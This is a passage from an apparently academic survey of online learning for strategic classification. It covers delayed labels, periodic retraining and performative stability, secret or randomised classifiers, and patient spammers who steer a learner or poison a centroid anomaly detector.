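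*A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (2026) splits the regret differently, into the regret the learner would have without delay and a term for how far its predictions drift while feedback is on the way. This gives better bounds for a learner that sees only the loss of its own choice and so has to estimate slopes, like the one of Dong and colleagues. The bound is of order $\sqrt{d_{\text{tot}}} + T^{3/4}\sqrt{k}$, where $d_{\text{tot}}$ is the sum of all the delays, $T$ the number of rounds and $k$ the number of parameters. For one parameter, a million rounds and a delay of 99, the first term is about 10,000 and the second about 32,000. Delay therefore matters less for a learner with such limited feedback, because it learns slowly even without delay.

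Joulani and colleagues assume that the length of the delay does not depend on the learner's decision. This is a problem for filters, because a filter that blocks a message may never receive its label.

### Updating once per block

Late labels still leave the learner free to change its version in every round. Many operators can't do that either, because each release takes work. If the learner updates only every $B$ rounds, it can treat each block as one large round whose loss is the average over the block. There are $T/B$ of these, so a learner with a $\sqrt{T}$ bound has regret of at most $\sqrt{T/B}$ on them. Each stands for $B$ real rounds, which gives

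$$B\sqrt{T/B} = \sqrt{BT}.$$

With $B = 100$, the bound is ten times as large as with an update in every round, so for a million rounds it rises from 1,000 to 10,000. With $B = 10{,}000$, it reaches 100,000, a tenth of all rounds.

This looks much milder than the factor of $W$ in the mistake bound, but it depends on an assumption that attackers can break by watching the current version. When no classifier is perfect, a learner can generally keep its regret for mistakes sublinear only by drawing its version at random, and the adversary must choose the input before seeing the draw. With blocks, the adversary must choose all $B$ inputs before seeing the version drawn for the block.

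In a simple example, there are two kinds of spam and two classifiers, each of which stops a different kind and lets the other in. The learner draws one classifier at the start of each block of 100 messages. After the first message, the spammers know which one it drew, so they make the other 99 the kind that gets in. Over a million rounds, the learner makes at least 990,000 mistakes. The better classifier would have made at most 500,000, because each message gets past only one of them. Regret is therefore at least 490,000, while the formula gives about 10,000.

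The stamp example shows the same loss of protection when a perfect classifier exists. Random draws reduced the expected number of mistakes in that example from nine to about 1.9. With blocks of 100 letters, the expected number is about 190 if the spammers must choose each block's letters in advance. If they can first see which colour the block's version accepts, the expected number is close to the 900 mistakes a deterministic learner would make.

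The bound does hold for some learners whose current version attackers can see. For convex losses such as the logistic loss, gradient descent keeps regret low without any random draw, even if the adversary picks each loss after seeing the current version. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) defines a no-regret learner as one that keeps regret low against such an adversary. But the guarantee is then about the convex loss, not the number of mistakes. A learner can also update its probabilities once per block and still make a fresh draw for every message, so that attackers know the probabilities but not the result of each draw.

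### Does periodic retraining ever settle?

An operator who retrains every month may eventually reach a version that needs no further changes. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) works out when this happens. The paper calls a prediction performative if it changes the data it is meant to predict, and treats strategic classification as a special case.

Write $A(\theta', \theta)$ for the average loss of the version with parameters $\theta'$ on the inputs and labels that result when the version with parameters $\theta$ is in force. Each retraining fits the next version to the data that the present one has brought about, so it picks $\theta_{t+1}$ such that

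$$A(\theta_{t+1}, \theta_t) = \min_{\theta'} A(\theta', \theta_t).$$

A version is performatively stable if this step returns the same version. It is performatively optimal if it minimises $A(\theta, \theta)$, its loss on the data that results from its own use. In strategic classification, the performatively optimal version is the learner's solution to the Stackelberg game.

There may be no stable version. One example in the paper can be read as a traffic forecast, a number from 0 (an empty road) to 1 (a full one). Drivers all stay away if the forecast is ½ or more, and all come if it is lower. An operator who retrains on the latest data forecasts 1, sees an empty road, forecasts 0, sees a full one, and repeats this forever. The squared error is 1 every time, the worst possible, whereas a constant forecast of ½ would have an error of ¼.

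The effect of the delay depends heavily on how the operator retrains the model. If the operator fits each forecast to all the data so far instead of only the latest data, the forecasts are 1, 0, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖ and so on, approaching ½.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining on the latest data settles under three conditions:

- The loss is strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards everywhere at a rate of at least some $\gamma > 0$.
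- The loss is smooth, so that its slope changes by at most $\beta$ times the change in the parameters or in the data.
- The data respond mildly to the version. If the parameters move by a distance $s$, the data have to move by at most $\varepsilon s$ on average to turn the old distribution into the new one.

If $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, there is exactly one stable version, and each retraining multiplies the distance from it by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. When the version changes, the senders respond, which moves the minimum of the loss. Strong convexity limits how far the minimum moves, and the condition ensures that it moves less than the version did.

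The factor $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ determines how many times an operator must retrain to get close to the stable version. If it is 0.5, seven retrainings bring the model a hundred times closer. If it is 0.9, that takes about 44 retrainings, or nearly four years for an operator who retrains monthly.

These figures assume that the learner sees the whole distribution each time. With finite samples, the theorem requires a weaker response, $\varepsilon < \gamma/(2\beta)$, and a number of examples per version that grows exponentially with the number of features. A version may therefore have to stay deployed for a long time to collect enough data to train the next one.

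None of the three conditions can be dropped. For example, if the loss is convex but not strongly convex, retraining can jump between two extremes forever, no matter how weakly the data respond. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) finds the same limit of $\gamma/\beta$ for learners that take gradient steps instead of retraining fully. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) trains on data from the last two versions, and its guarantee holds for a factor of up to about 1.15 instead of 1, though it measures the response slightly differently. Going back more than five versions gives a weaker guarantee than using the latest version alone.

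A spammer who only wants to pass the filter violates the mild-response condition. In the trust-score filter with a reach of 2.5, a spammer with a true score of 5 raises his score to 7.5 if the threshold is 7.5. If the threshold is 7.51, he can't reach it, so he stays at 5. Any increase in the threshold above 7.5, however small, changes his score by 2.5, so no value of $\varepsilon$ is large enough. The loan applicants in Perdomo and colleagues' simulation respond much more smoothly, shifting each changeable feature in proportion to its weight.

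### A stable version can be a bad one

Even when retraining settles, it may settle on a poor threshold. In the earlier example with a reach of 2.5, spam and genuine mail both arrive with a score of exactly 7, and no other threshold does better than 7 on the recorded messages. The threshold of 7 is therefore stable, even though it makes the most mistakes any threshold can make on these two senders and a threshold of 8 would make none.

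Retraining can also replace the deployed classifier with a worse one. Of the two classifiers from Chen and colleagues, $h$ is performatively optimal, but $h'$ is the stable one, so a learner that starts with $h$ switches to $h'$ at the first retraining and stays there.

Perdomo and colleagues show that if the loss is strongly convex and changes by at most $L$ times any change in the data, every stable version lies within $2L\varepsilon/\gamma$ of every optimal one. This distance is small when the response is mild. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases where $\varepsilon$ is between half the limit for convergence and the limit itself, so retraining converges, but the only stable version has the highest loss of any version.

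Farina and Perdomo need no condition on how people respond, because they look for a stable mixture of versions instead of a single stable version. If a no-regret learner produces the versions $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_T$, a mixture that uses one of them at random each time is stable up to an error of $R_{\text{ext}}/T$, meaning that no single classifier would have a loss lower by more than this error on the data that the mixture brings about. The proof is short because external regret measures how much better a fixed classifier would have done on the recorded inputs, and these inputs are samples from the distributions that the versions brought about. Such a mixture exists even in the traffic example, where no single version is stable.

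The result explains why ordinary retraining often stabilizes, but it has the same weakness as external regret. The learner that ends up using $h'$ almost all the time has low external regret, so its mixture is stable, yet it makes more mistakes than one that keeps $h$. The theorem covers learners that release a new version after every update. Farina and Perdomo say it is an open question whether similar methods that make many updates between releases also lead to stability.

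### When the learner is faster than the senders

All of this assumes that senders respond at once. *Game-Theoretic Cybersecurity* (2024), a survey of models in which an attacker plays against a defender, notes that the outcome can change dramatically depending on how fast and in what order the players move. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021), Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues study the effect of speed and order for classifiers.

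Their example is a spam filter. If the filter stays in place for many months, spammers do best to write whatever gets past it. If the operator retrains it every couple of hours and the spammers rewrite their mail only once a week, the version they see when they write hardly matters. Their success over the week depends on how the filter changes after it is retrained on the new mail, so they should choose the mail that leads to the changes most favourable to them. In this second case, the spammers move first in the Stackelberg game and the filter moves second.

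Zrnic and colleagues divide time into epochs. The slower side moves once at the start of each epoch, and the faster side then makes a fixed number of updates. The senders' pace is given, and the learner chooses whether to be slower or faster than them. Zrnic and colleagues assume that the senders' regret per move tends to zero. They prove that, if the two speeds differ enough, the learner can steer play towards the Stackelberg solution in which the slower side leads.

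A slow learner leads, but if it doesn't know how senders will respond, it has to try slightly different versions and wait for the response to each. After $T$ epochs with $d$ parameters, the bound on its total excess loss is of order $\sqrt{d}\,T^{3/4}$, so halving the bound on the excess loss per epoch takes sixteen times as many epochs. A fast learner only has to fit the current data, for example by gradient descent.

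Zrnic and colleagues give cases in which both the learner and the senders do better if the senders lead than if the learner leads. The simplest case uses linear regression. The true outcome is $x \cdot b$ plus noise, where the true features $x$ average zero. To raise their predicted outcomes, all senders shift their features by the same vector, which can have any length up to $B$.

If the learner leads, it protects itself by shrinking its weights to $b/(1+B^2)$, and the senders then shift by the full $B$. If the senders lead with a shift of length $m$, the learner refits, and their gain comes to $m/(1+m^2)$ times the length of $b$. This is largest at $m = 1$. A longer shift would make the learner trust the features so much less that the senders would lose by it, so they hold back. For $B = 2$ and a $b$ of length 1, the results are:

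| | Learner leads | Senders lead |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the shift | 2 | 1 |
| Senders' gain | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Learner's loss beyond the noise | 0.4 | 0.25 |

If $B$ is 1 or less, the order makes no difference. The example also depends on the formula having no constant term. If it had one, the learner could subtract a shift that everybody makes, and nobody would gain anything in either order.

The second case is closer to a filter. The learner uses logistic regression, and only senders with the negative label, such as spammers, shift their features. For any original data, neither side does worse if the senders lead than if the learner leads, and in some cases both do strictly better. Zrnic and colleagues ran simulations with 100 data points, 50,000 epochs and 200 fast updates per epoch. With a maximum shift of 2, both sides clearly did better when the senders led if 10% or 50% of the data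 points were genuine. When 90% were genuine, or when the maximum shift was 1, both orders gave the same result.

In a repeat of the experiment, the senders incurred a penalty that grew with the square of the shift, and there were 100 fast updates per epoch. Both sides again did better with the senders leading, but the difference disappeared when the penalty was large and 90% of the data points were genuine. All the experiments use artificial data and score the learner by logistic loss, not by the number of spam messages that get in.

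In the trust-score filter, frequent retraining is not enough if a spammer can match a genuine sender's score. Suppose only spammers manipulate their scores, and a spammer with a true score of 5 commits to one score for a week. With a reach of 1.5, he can get to 6.5 at most, and a filter that retrains every hour soon stops him without blocking the genuine sender at 7. With a reach of 2.5, he picks exactly 7, and the filter has to accept both or reject both, however often it retrains.

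A learner also needs recent information to count as fast. A bank that retrains daily on month-old labels is slower than launderers who change their methods every week. Zrnic and colleagues treat the senders' pace as fixed, but note that senders may be able to choose it. If both sides then want to lead, each has a reason to move more slowly than the other, which might prevent any interaction at all.

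## Does it help if attackers see only old versions or a random draw?

If a learner updates its classifier faster than attackers adapt, they see only an old version. An operator can get the same effect by keeping the current version secret, or can draw each version at random so that nobody knows which comes next. Both approaches rest on the intuition that people can't game a rule they don't know.

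The example of the spammer from the threshold chase seems to confirm this. With a reach of 2.5, he got past the halfway rule every time. Suppose he now sees only the version before the current one and raises his score to exactly that version's threshold. After he gets in at 6, the threshold moves to 6.5, but he still sees 6, so his next message fails. Then he sees 6.5 and succeeds again. A delay of one message halves his success rate, and a delay of nine cuts it to a tenth.

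But the attacker can also raise his score to 7.5, his maximum, every time. That gets him past every threshold the halfway rule produces, so he doesn't need to see any of them. And the delay can hurt genuine senders. If the learner switches from 6.75 to the perfect threshold of 8, the genuine sender at 7 still believes his score is good enough, so he leaves it alone and the filter rejects him.

### Senders who know only the past

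Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, work out what this kind of secrecy costs in general. In round $t$ the sender knows all the earlier versions $f_1, \dots, f_{t-1}$ but not the current one. Let $f_s(z)$ be 1 if version $s$ accepts the features $z$, and 0 if it rejects them. The sender estimates his chances with $z$ by a weighted average,

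$$\tilde f_t(z) = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{t-1} \gamma^{\,t-1-s} f_s(z)}{\sum_{s=1}^{t-1} \gamma^{\,t-1-s}},$$

and submits whichever features within his reach have the highest estimate. The memory factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. As it approaches 0, only the last version counts, as for a student who assumes that this year's admission rule is last year's. As it approaches 1, the estimate becomes the plain average of all past versions.

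The learner is deterministic, and some classifier in the class $H$ is perfect. As before, $d$ is the ordinary Littlestone dimension and $\Delta$ counts the changes one sender can make. When senders see the current version, the best guarantee is of order $d\Delta$, up to a logarithm. When they see only the past, Shao and colleagues can guarantee a number of mistakes of order

$$\min\left\{\frac{d\,k_{\text{in}}\,\Delta \ln(k_{\text{in}}\Delta)}{1-\gamma},\ |H|\right\}.$$

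Here $k_{\text{in}}$ is the maximum in-degree of the manipulation graph, the largest number of different true features that attackers can change into the same submitted features. Secrecy therefore introduces two extra factors, $1/(1-\gamma)$ and $k_{\text{in}}$.

The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ comes from senders who keep responding to a rule that the learner has already dropped. Suppose letters come in many languages, and each is plain or has a blue or a green stamp. Senders can make the same changes as in the earlier stamp example. For each language, there is a classifier that accepts green stamps in that language, blue stamps in all the others, and nothing else. If senders see the current version, the learner starts by accepting blue stamps in every language. Its first mistake can only happen in the language where the correct classifier accepts green, so it switches to green there and never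 errs again.

Now suppose senders know only past versions. Genuine senders with plain letters in the exceptional language have long got through by adding blue stamps. Then a spam letter with a blue stamp gets in, and the learner switches to the perfect classifier, which rejects the genuine senders while they keep using blue. After $n$ rounds of the new version, the senders' estimate is about $1-\gamma^n$ for green and $\gamma^n$ for blue, so they switch to green only when $\gamma^n$ falls below ½. If such a sender arrives in every round, the perfect classifier makes 7 mistakes with $\gamma = 0.9$ and 69 with $\gamma = 0.99$. If senders use a plain average, the mistakes continue for about as long as the old version was in use.

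Shao and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an adversary can force any deterministic learner to make on the order of $\min\{d/(1-\gamma), |H|\}$ mistakes, even when $k_{\text{in}} = \Delta = 2$.

The factor $k_{\text{in}}$ relates to what the learner can learn from senders it rejects. Rejected senders who see the current version leave their features unchanged and so reveal their true ones, but a sender who is guessing may change his features and still be rejected. In the earlier example with ten stamp colours, each classifier accepts one colour. Suppose the last version accepted plain letters and the current one rejects everything. A genuine sender with a red stamp takes it off and is rejected. The learner sees a genuine plain letter, which any of the ten classifiers would have accepted after the sender's response, so it learns nothing. If he had seen the current version, he would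 have left the stamp on, and the learner would have known that red was the right colour.

Shao and colleagues prove a lower bound of order $d\,k_{\text{in}}\Delta$ as $\gamma$ approaches 0, provided that $\Delta$ exceeds $k_{\text{in}}$ by a constant factor. A bound of the same order applies even when senders see the current version, if those with no chance of acceptance may still move arbitrarily. The factor $k_{\text{in}}$ therefore comes from rejected senders moving, and secrecy contributes only by giving them a reason to move.

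### Why a secretive learner has to change slowly

To achieve the first part of the guarantee, the learner keeps each version until it has made

$$\left\lceil \frac{\ln 3}{\ln(1/\gamma)} \right\rceil + 1$$

mistakes, and learns only from the last of them. That is 12 mistakes for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 111 for $\gamma = 0.99$. By then, older versions make up at most a third of the senders' average. Features that the current version accepts have an estimate of at least ⅔, and those it rejects have at most ⅓, so anyone who can reach acceptable features goes to them. The learner has in effect imposed a replacement delay on itself. This is awkward for the idea of combining secrecy with frequent change, because the learner needs to hold still until senders have caught up.

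The second part of the guarantee, $|H|$, comes from a different method. The learner accepts whatever any surviving classifier accepts, and crosses out classifiers only when spam gets in. Every version so far has therefore accepted the features that the perfect classifier accepts, so genuine senders have a safe choice. A wrong rejection can happen only in the round right after the learner crosses out a classifier, so the learner makes at most $2|H|$ mistakes in total.

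These are worst-case results. The adversary chooses the order of the senders, ties between equally promising features go against the learner, and because the learner is deterministic, the adversary can calculate every future version in advance. Shao and colleagues leave open what happens with randomised learners or when no classifier is perfect, and whether both extra factors can be unavoidable at the same time. In their model, secrecy does harm only while the learner is still searching for the perfect classifier. If the operator uses that classifier from the start, senders have only one version to learn about.

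Their senders also know every past version exactly and never experiment. Some standard learning methods do experiment, occasionally choosing the second-best option. For senders who use such methods, Shao and colleagues give an example with only two classifiers in which the number of mistakes grows at least on the order of $\sqrt{T}$. Some of these mistakes would occur even if the learner had used the perfect classifier throughout, because a genuine sender who experiments will sometimes pick the wrong features.

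### Hiding the draw or showing it

An operator can also publish probabilities and draw a classifier from them for each input, instead of hiding old decisions. Ahmadi and colleagues compare drawing the classifier after the sender responds to the probabilities with drawing it first and showing it to the sender. In both cases, the adversary who chooses the next sender knows only the probabilities.

The stamp example shows the difference. Suppose the learner draws each of the ten colours with probability 1/10.

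| Sender | Error rate if he sees only the probabilities | Error rate if he sees the draw |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine, plain letter | 90% | 0% |
| Spam, red stamp | 10% | 10% |

A genuine sender who sees the draw adds the right stamp, but one who sees only the probabilities has to guess and is wrong nine times out of ten. The spammer does equally well either way, because he can use only the stamp he has.

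Other probabilities don't solve the problem. Assume that moving is free, and consider what the adversary can do:

- If the learner accepts plain letters with probability ½ or more, he picks a spammer with a stamp, who takes it off.
- If it accepts some colour with probability ½ or more, he picks a spammer with a stamp of that colour.
- If it accepts nothing with probability ½ or more, he picks a genuine sender with a plain letter.

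The learner errs with probability at least ½ in every round. As in the deterministic case, the best of the ten classifiers errs in at most a tenth of the rounds, so Stackelberg regret is at least $0.4T$. Ahmadi and colleagues show that the adversary can still force an error rate of about a quarter when a move costs slightly more than half of what acceptance is worth.

When senders see the draw, regret can be sublinear, and the best algorithms reduce it to order $\sqrt{T}$. Ahmadi and colleagues explain this by distinguishing the adversary from the sender. The adversary wants the learner to err and would use the draw to pick the worst possible sender, so the learner should hide the draw from the adversary. The sender only wants to be accepted and responds predictably to a known classifier, so the learner benefits from letting the sender see it.

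### When the adversary sees the draw too

The guarantee fails if the adversary can wait for the draw before choosing the sender. Pokutta and Xu (2021), in *Adversaries in Online Learning Revisited*, call such an adversary anticipatory. A non-anticipatory adversary may know everything about past rounds, but his choice is independent of the current draw. For the ten colours and a million letters, if each sender would defeat at most one of the ten classifiers, the best of them makes at most 100,000 mistakes. The learner's results depend on who sees the draw before acting:

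| Who sees the draw | Learner's mistakes |
|---|---|
| Nobody | an adversary can force at least 500,000 on average |
| The sender only | at most about 112,000 on average, with the best algorithm |
| The adversary and the sender | an adversary can force 1,000,000 |

Pokutta and Xu illustrate the problem with a learner that gives each of several experts a weight. If the learner predicts the weighted average of their opinions, it makes no random draw, and its guarantee holds whether or not the adversary sees the current choice. If it instead draws one expert according to the weights and uses that expert's prediction, the usual proof shows that its expected loss is no more than the loss of the average, but this step assumes that the input does not depend on the draw. They write that, as a rule of thumb, deterministic algorithms with guarantees against adversaries keep them when the adversary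 sees the current choice, while algorithms that need randomness lose them.

Researchers have made this mistake in print. Pokutta and Xu examine a method for robust optimisation, which means finding the plan that does best in the worst case. The method pairs a randomised learner with an opponent who replies to each draw. In their small counterexample, according to the method's theorem, it should find a plan with a worst-case value close to 1. But the best possible plan has a value of 0, and the method's plan never does better than −0.2.

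A filter faces an anticipatory adversary whenever a randomly drawn version stays in use. This is why random draws gave almost no protection in the earlier example with blocks of 100 messages.

Drawing a new classifier for each message hides the draw from the adversary, but usually from the sender too, so the learner is back in the case described in the first row of the table. A spammer is both adversary and sender. He chooses which message to send and how to disguise it, so the operator can't show him the draw for one choice and hide it for the other. The favourable arrangement, where the sender sees the draw but the adversary doesn't, suits lending better, because an applicant can tidy up his credit history after seeing the rule but can't exchange it for somebody else's.

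### A lottery that works because nobody sees the result

Hiding the draw is sometimes better. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* has an example with two possible scores. Half the applicants are qualified and have a score of 2. The rest are unqualified and have a score of 1, which they can raise to 2 by giving up half the value of being accepted. Every deterministic classifier classifies only half the applicants correctly, because if it accepts a score of 2 but not 1, all the unqualified applicants raise their scores to 2 and are accepted.

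The operator could also accept everyone at 2 and hold a lottery that gives those at 1 a 50% chance of acceptance. Moving to 2 would raise an unqualified applicant's chance by 50 percentage points but leave him neither better nor worse off overall, so he stays where he is. The operator then classifies 75% of applicants correctly. If applicants could see the lottery result before deciding whether to move, unqualified applicants who lost would move to 2, and accuracy would fall back to 50%.

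Hiding the draw helps here because only unqualified people have any reason to move, and hiding it makes moving less worthwhile for them. It hurt in the stamp example because genuine senders had to change their letters to get in and were left guessing.

A lottery can even separate people who could otherwise imitate each other without effort. In another example, applicants are split equally among scores 1, 2 and 3, and those at 2 and 3 are qualified. Moving from 1 to 2 takes no effort, while moving to 3 from either score takes effort equal to 0.9 of the value of acceptance. The operator accepts everyone at 3, nobody at 2 and a tenth of those at 1. The qualified people at 2 move to 3. Those at 1 stay, because the gain from a higher chance of acceptance at 3 only matches the effort of moving. Accuracy is about 97%, compared with at most 67% for any deterministic classifier.

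Ahmadi and colleagues find that a lottery under which nobody moves can still do badly if an adversary chooses the applicants. In the stamp example with costly moves, the adversary can make such a lottery err about a quarter of the time. This doesn't contradict the lottery examples, which assume a fixed population.

A more practical difficulty is that the operator has to keep using the lottery. Once nobody moves, the recorded scores are all true, so in the first example accepting only applicants at 2 would be right every time. The paper proves that, under mild conditions on the costs of moving, any lottery more accurate than every deterministic classifier gives the operator a similar temptation to abandon it. A classifier that retrains on its latest data would drop the lottery at the next update. The unqualified applicants would then start moving, and accuracy would fall to 50%.

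The paper therefore suggests adding noise to the features instead, for example by restricting the information the operator receives. The operator can't reverse this as easily. In one of the paper's examples, the best deterministic classifier is more accurate with noisy features than with exact ones. In others, two groups are equally qualified but one can manipulate the feature more easily, and the right amount of noise makes the classifier equally accurate for both. All these results concern a single feature, and the paper gives no general rule for when noise helps.

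### When outsiders have to estimate the rule

Most people who face a secret classifier have only hints about it, not exact copies of old versions or published probabilities. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) mention a German project that collected credit reports from volunteers to reverse-engineer the secret formula of SCHUFA, a credit-scoring company. In their model, senders see how the classifier decided on a sample of other people, estimate the classifier from those decisions, and respond to their estimate. The "price of opacity" is the classifier's error rate when senders rely on such estimates minus its error rate when everyone knows the classifier exactly.

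Small errors in the estimate can have large effects. Suppose a trust-score filter has a threshold of 8 and everyone has a reach of 1.5. Genuine senders have true scores spread evenly between 7 and 10, and spammers have 5 or less. If the operator publishes the threshold, the filter makes no mistakes. Suppose instead that senders estimate it at 7.9. The estimate is wrong only about scores between 7.9 and 8, where about 3% of genuine senders start. But genuine senders who start below 7.9 move only to 7.9, so the filter rejects everyone who started between 7 and 8, a third of all genuine senders.

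Nobody can do better against a classifier by responding to a mistaken picture of it, so secrecy can only turn acceptances into rejections. The price of opacity, meaning the error that secrecy adds, is therefore the share of all inputs that are genuine and rejected only because of secrecy, minus the share that are spam and rejected for the same reason. The spam share can't exceed the published classifier's error rate, because the published classifier would have accepted that spam. So if secrecy changes the decision on a share of inputs greater than twice that error rate, it increases error and the operator does better to publish.

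Secrecy can also reduce the classifier's error. Suppose the threshold is 7, a spammer at 5 can raise his score by up to 2.5, and genuine senders score 7 or above. If the threshold is public, the spammer always gets in. If it is secret and he estimates it at 6.9, he always fails, while genuine senders still pass without adjusting anything. This favours secrecy for mail filters, where most genuine senders never adjust their messages, and publication for lending, where honest applicants also work on their scores. But the gain is fragile, because the spammer still gets in if he estimates 7.1 or aims a little above his estimate to be safe.

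An operator who could predict the senders' estimate of the classifier could plan for their responses when choosing it, much as if it were published. Ghalme and colleagues consider such prediction unrealistic, and point out that an operator who hides the classifier can no longer tell how people will respond. In their experiments, on artificial data and a large set of loan requests, the "price of opacity", meaning the extra error caused by hiding the classifier, could be quite large. Secrecy most harmed loan applicants with few social connections, who had fewer other people's results to learn from.

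## What if attackers behave today so as to change tomorrow's model?

Policy regret covers opponents who remember earlier versions of the classifier, but the other guarantees so far assume that senders want only the best decision on their current message. A spammer who will write again tomorrow also cares about tomorrow's version. The learner retrains on today's messages, so the spammer may accept a worse result now to get a version that suits him better.

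The assumption of myopic senders is reasonable if each sender appears only once. The proofs also depend on it. The biased vote, for example, relies on rejected senders not having changed their features. A sender who plans ahead might change his features to others that he knows the filter rejects. The learner would then mistake these for his original features and might discard the perfect classifier.

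### Giving up one message to get many through

In the trust-score filter, sacrificing a single message can be enough to change tomorrow's model. In one example, the learner always uses the middle threshold of those it hasn't ruled out, and the reach is 2.5. The attacker sends spam with a true score of 5 and a harmless newsletter with a true score of 7.

1. The threshold starts at 5 and the spam gets in. The learner rules out 5 and everything below it, and moves to 7.5.
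2. A myopic attacker would now get in once more, at 7.5, and the next threshold would stop him.
3. This attacker sends the newsletter first and leaves its score at 7, although he could easily raise it. The filter rejects it and the learner finds out that it was genuine.
4. The learner assumes that the sender couldn't reach 7.5, so it rules out 7.5 and every higher threshold.

The learner has thrown away every threshold that would have stopped the spammer, and he can reach all those that are left, from 5.1 to 7.4. As more spam gets in, the learner raises the threshold to 7.4 at most, and then it has no candidates left. If it stays at 7.4, the spam gets in every time. The guarantee of at most six mistakes no longer applies, because it relied on genuine senders raising their scores whenever that would get them in.

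### How much a patient attacker will give up

Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, study senders who plan ahead but care less about the distant future. If $v_t$ is the sender's payoff in round $t$, between 0 and 1, he maximises

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^t v_t,$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an accepted message ten rounds from now is worth about a third as much as one today, and his whole future is worth at most $1/(1-\gamma) = 10$ rounds. The discount can stand for impatience, or for the chance that the sender has to leave the game. He knows the learner's algorithm and can work out how his behaviour will affect later versions. The learner doesn't know his payoffs.

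The remedy is to make the learner react slowly. Suppose it uses each response only after $D$ rounds have passed. Whatever the sender does now, he can't influence any version before then. From that point on, steering can improve his payoff by at most 1 per round, which is worth at most

$$\gamma^D + \gamma^{D+1} + \gamma^{D+2} + \dots = \frac{\gamma^D}{1-\gamma}$$

to him today. For $\gamma = 0.9$ and $D = 50$ this is about 0.05. Without the wait, the same sum is 10.

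A rational attacker won't give up more than he can gain. Suppose delivering the newsletter is worth 1 to him. If raising its score takes 0.1 in effort, he loses 0.9 by holding it back. With a wait of 50 rounds, the later gain won't make up for that loss, so he raises the score and the learner gets honest evidence. But if raising the score takes 0.97 in effort, he loses only 0.03 by holding back, and he may still do it. The learner therefore also needs an algorithm that tolerates responses slightly worse than the attacker's best one. Haghtalab and colleagues reduce the problem of patient attackers to these two requirements, reacting slowly and tolerating small errors.

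### What the wait costs

The obvious way to wait is to run interleaved copies of the learner, as with late labels. A wait of $D$ rounds then multiplies a $\sqrt{T}$ regret bound by $\sqrt{D+1}$, which is $\sqrt{51}$, or about 7, for $D = 50$. More patient attackers make the wait much longer. These are the waits that keep the gain from steering to about 0.05:

| Discount factor | Most the future is worth, in rounds | Wait needed, in rounds | Factor on a $\sqrt{T}$ bound |
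|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | about 50 | about 7 |
| 0.99 | 100 | about 760 | about 28 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | about 9,900 | about 100 |

Over a million rounds, the wait in the top row raises the bound from 1,000 to about 7,100, still under 1% of all rounds. The wait is worthwhile here because an attacker who can steer freely may cause mistakes at a steady rate, as in the newsletter example. In the bottom row the bound rises to about 100,000, a tenth of all rounds, so the case for waiting is much weaker. If most attackers appear only once, the wait only does harm, because they weren't steering anyway and the filter now takes longer to stop them. The wait also does more damage for a learner with a fixed mistake bound, because it multiplies that bound by 51 instead of 7.

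Waiting out an attacker weakens the guarantee more when the filter is busy, because the attacker discounts by the day while the learner's delay is counted in messages from all senders. If he sends one message a day and discounts by 0.9 per day, the learner has to wait about 50 days. At 10,000 messages a day, that is 500,000 rounds. This delay is even longer than that of the bank that waited thirty days for its labels, and the guarantee is weaker still.

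### The guarantee for strategic classification

Haghtalab and colleagues apply the method to the model of Dong and colleagues, in which spammers want as high a score as possible and genuine senders don't manipulate. They also assume that the cost of a change curves upwards at some minimum rate. A spammer who gives up at most $\varepsilon$ in payoff then sends something within a distance of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ of his best response, so the learner's loss changes only a little.

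With $d$ features, the learner's regret against myopic senders grows like $\sqrt{d}\,T^{3/4}$. Running $D$ copies on $T/D$ rounds each gives

$$D \cdot \sqrt{d}\left(\frac{T}{D}\right)^{3/4} = D^{1/4}\sqrt{d}\;T^{3/4}.$$

The wait must be about $1/(1-\gamma)$ rounds, times a logarithmic factor. Regret against patient senders is therefore larger by a factor of $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$, up to logarithmic factors and a term of order $d^2$. That factor is only 1.8 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 5.6 for $\gamma = 0.999$.

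The logarithm matters in practice because the proof needs an $\varepsilon$ far below 0.05. This learner estimates slopes from single observed losses, which magnifies small errors. For a million rounds, ten features, $\gamma = 0.9$ and the other constants set to 1, the formula gives $\varepsilon = 10^{-16}$ and a wait of 399 rounds, which multiplies the main term by about 4.5. This $\varepsilon$ is many trillions of times smaller than 0.05, but the wait is only about eight times longer because attackers discount future gains exponentially.

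The result doesn't carry over directly to a spammer who only wants to pass. If passing is almost exactly worth the effort, he is nearly indifferent between moving all the way to the boundary and not moving at all, so a tiny incentive can change his message completely. The learner also has to know $\gamma$ to choose how long to wait.

Interleaved copies aren't always necessary. A seller who posts a price for a returning buyer has a similar problem, since the buyer can refuse a fair price today in the hope of a lower one tomorrow. For a buyer with a fixed valuation, Haghtalab and colleagues have the seller try a new price in one round of each batch and charge a price already known to be safe in the other rounds. Waiting adds to the regret by an amount that doesn't depend on the number of rounds, instead of multiplying the regret. In their bound for strategic classification, waiting still multiplies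 the regret.

### Attackers with messages to spare

The wait limits how much a sender will sacrifice, but some senders, for example a spammer with thousands of throwaway accounts, lose almost nothing when the filter blocks a few extra messages. Even a gain of 0.05 may then be worth the trouble. Researchers who study poisoning therefore usually ignore the attacker's patience and assume a limit on how much of the training data he controls.

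*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) analyses a simple detector for network attacks. The detector keeps the average of its training points, called the centre, and raises an alarm for any input further than a radius $r$ from it. Inputs within the radius join the training data. The attacker has an exploit outside the radius and wants the detector to accept it. He always knows the algorithm and the current training data, and he can add data but can't alter existing data.

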